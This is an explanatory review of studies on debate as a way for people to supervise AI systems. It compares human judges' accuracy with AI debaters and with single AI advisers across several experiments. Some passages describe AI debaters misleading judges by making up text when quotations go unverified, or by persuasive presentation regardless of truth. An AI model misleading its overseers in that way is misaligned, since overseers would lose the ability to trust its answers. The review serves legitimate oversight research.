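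*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found no benefit from debate for the better half of 32 recruited judges, who had up to five minutes per judgement. Earlier work had found that extracts from the text improved judges' accuracy, but adding arguments to the extracts did not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges couldn't see the text at all. Those who watched two people debate were more accurate than those who questioned a single adviser, who might be arguing for either answer (p = 0.04).

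Khan, Hughes and colleagues (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024) used AI debaters and the same reading test that Wen and colleagues used for their time-limited raters. Only the debaters, not the judges, could read the story. A tool marked each quotation that appeared in the story, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those.

Without help, judges chose the right one of two answers 60% of the time. They reached 78% with a single AI adviser and 88% with a debate. In earlier research, people who had read the story scored 89% on questions of this kind. Measured against that figure, debate closed nearly all of the gap with readers, though Khan and colleagues expect the figure to be too low for the questions they picked.

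These judges lacked access to a short story rather than years of training, so once a debater quoted the right passage, they could understand it as well as anyone. They had also been selected, with 21 of 30 candidates kept, and given weeks of practice. The researchers warn that without verified quotations, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different story.

The single-adviser case matters because it resembles that of a chatbot trained on ratings, which also has no opponent to dispute its answers. In further tests with AI judges, making a single adviser more persuasive lowered the judge's accuracy, while making both debaters more persuasive raised it.

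Debate has done less well on questions where the judge lacks knowledge of the field. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on claims about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, including mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. It probably knew more about these subjects than the judges, but it had no answer key and no tool to verify quotations.

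The experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about their subject. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy in a separate group with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain looks larger than it is because the debate group started below 50% by chance, and people who changed their answers at random would also have moved towards 50%. The percentages imply that the group had 92 members, too few to distinguish 57.6% from guessing or from the other group's 48.8%. Pooling these judges with another group that read debates gives a more reliable figure of 61.3%, better than guessing but well below the 88% that Khan and colleagues found. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging controversial factual claims were right 70.1% of the time after a debate.

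According to Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier research, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Jain and colleagues' results fit this. On sentences where their AI fact-checker was less accurate than the raters, they also showed raters two opposing arguments from it, and the raters' accuracy didn't improve. The raters may have ignored both arguments, since their accuracy didn't rise where the AI was right or fall where it was wrong.

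Combining several judges' verdicts seems to help. When Carro and colleagues grouped their judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Accuracy barely changed when judges talked to one another after reading the debate, going from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it.

Combining judges' votes can't correct for a debater whose style appeals to most of them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that changing how one side presented its case moved 369 people's verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right.
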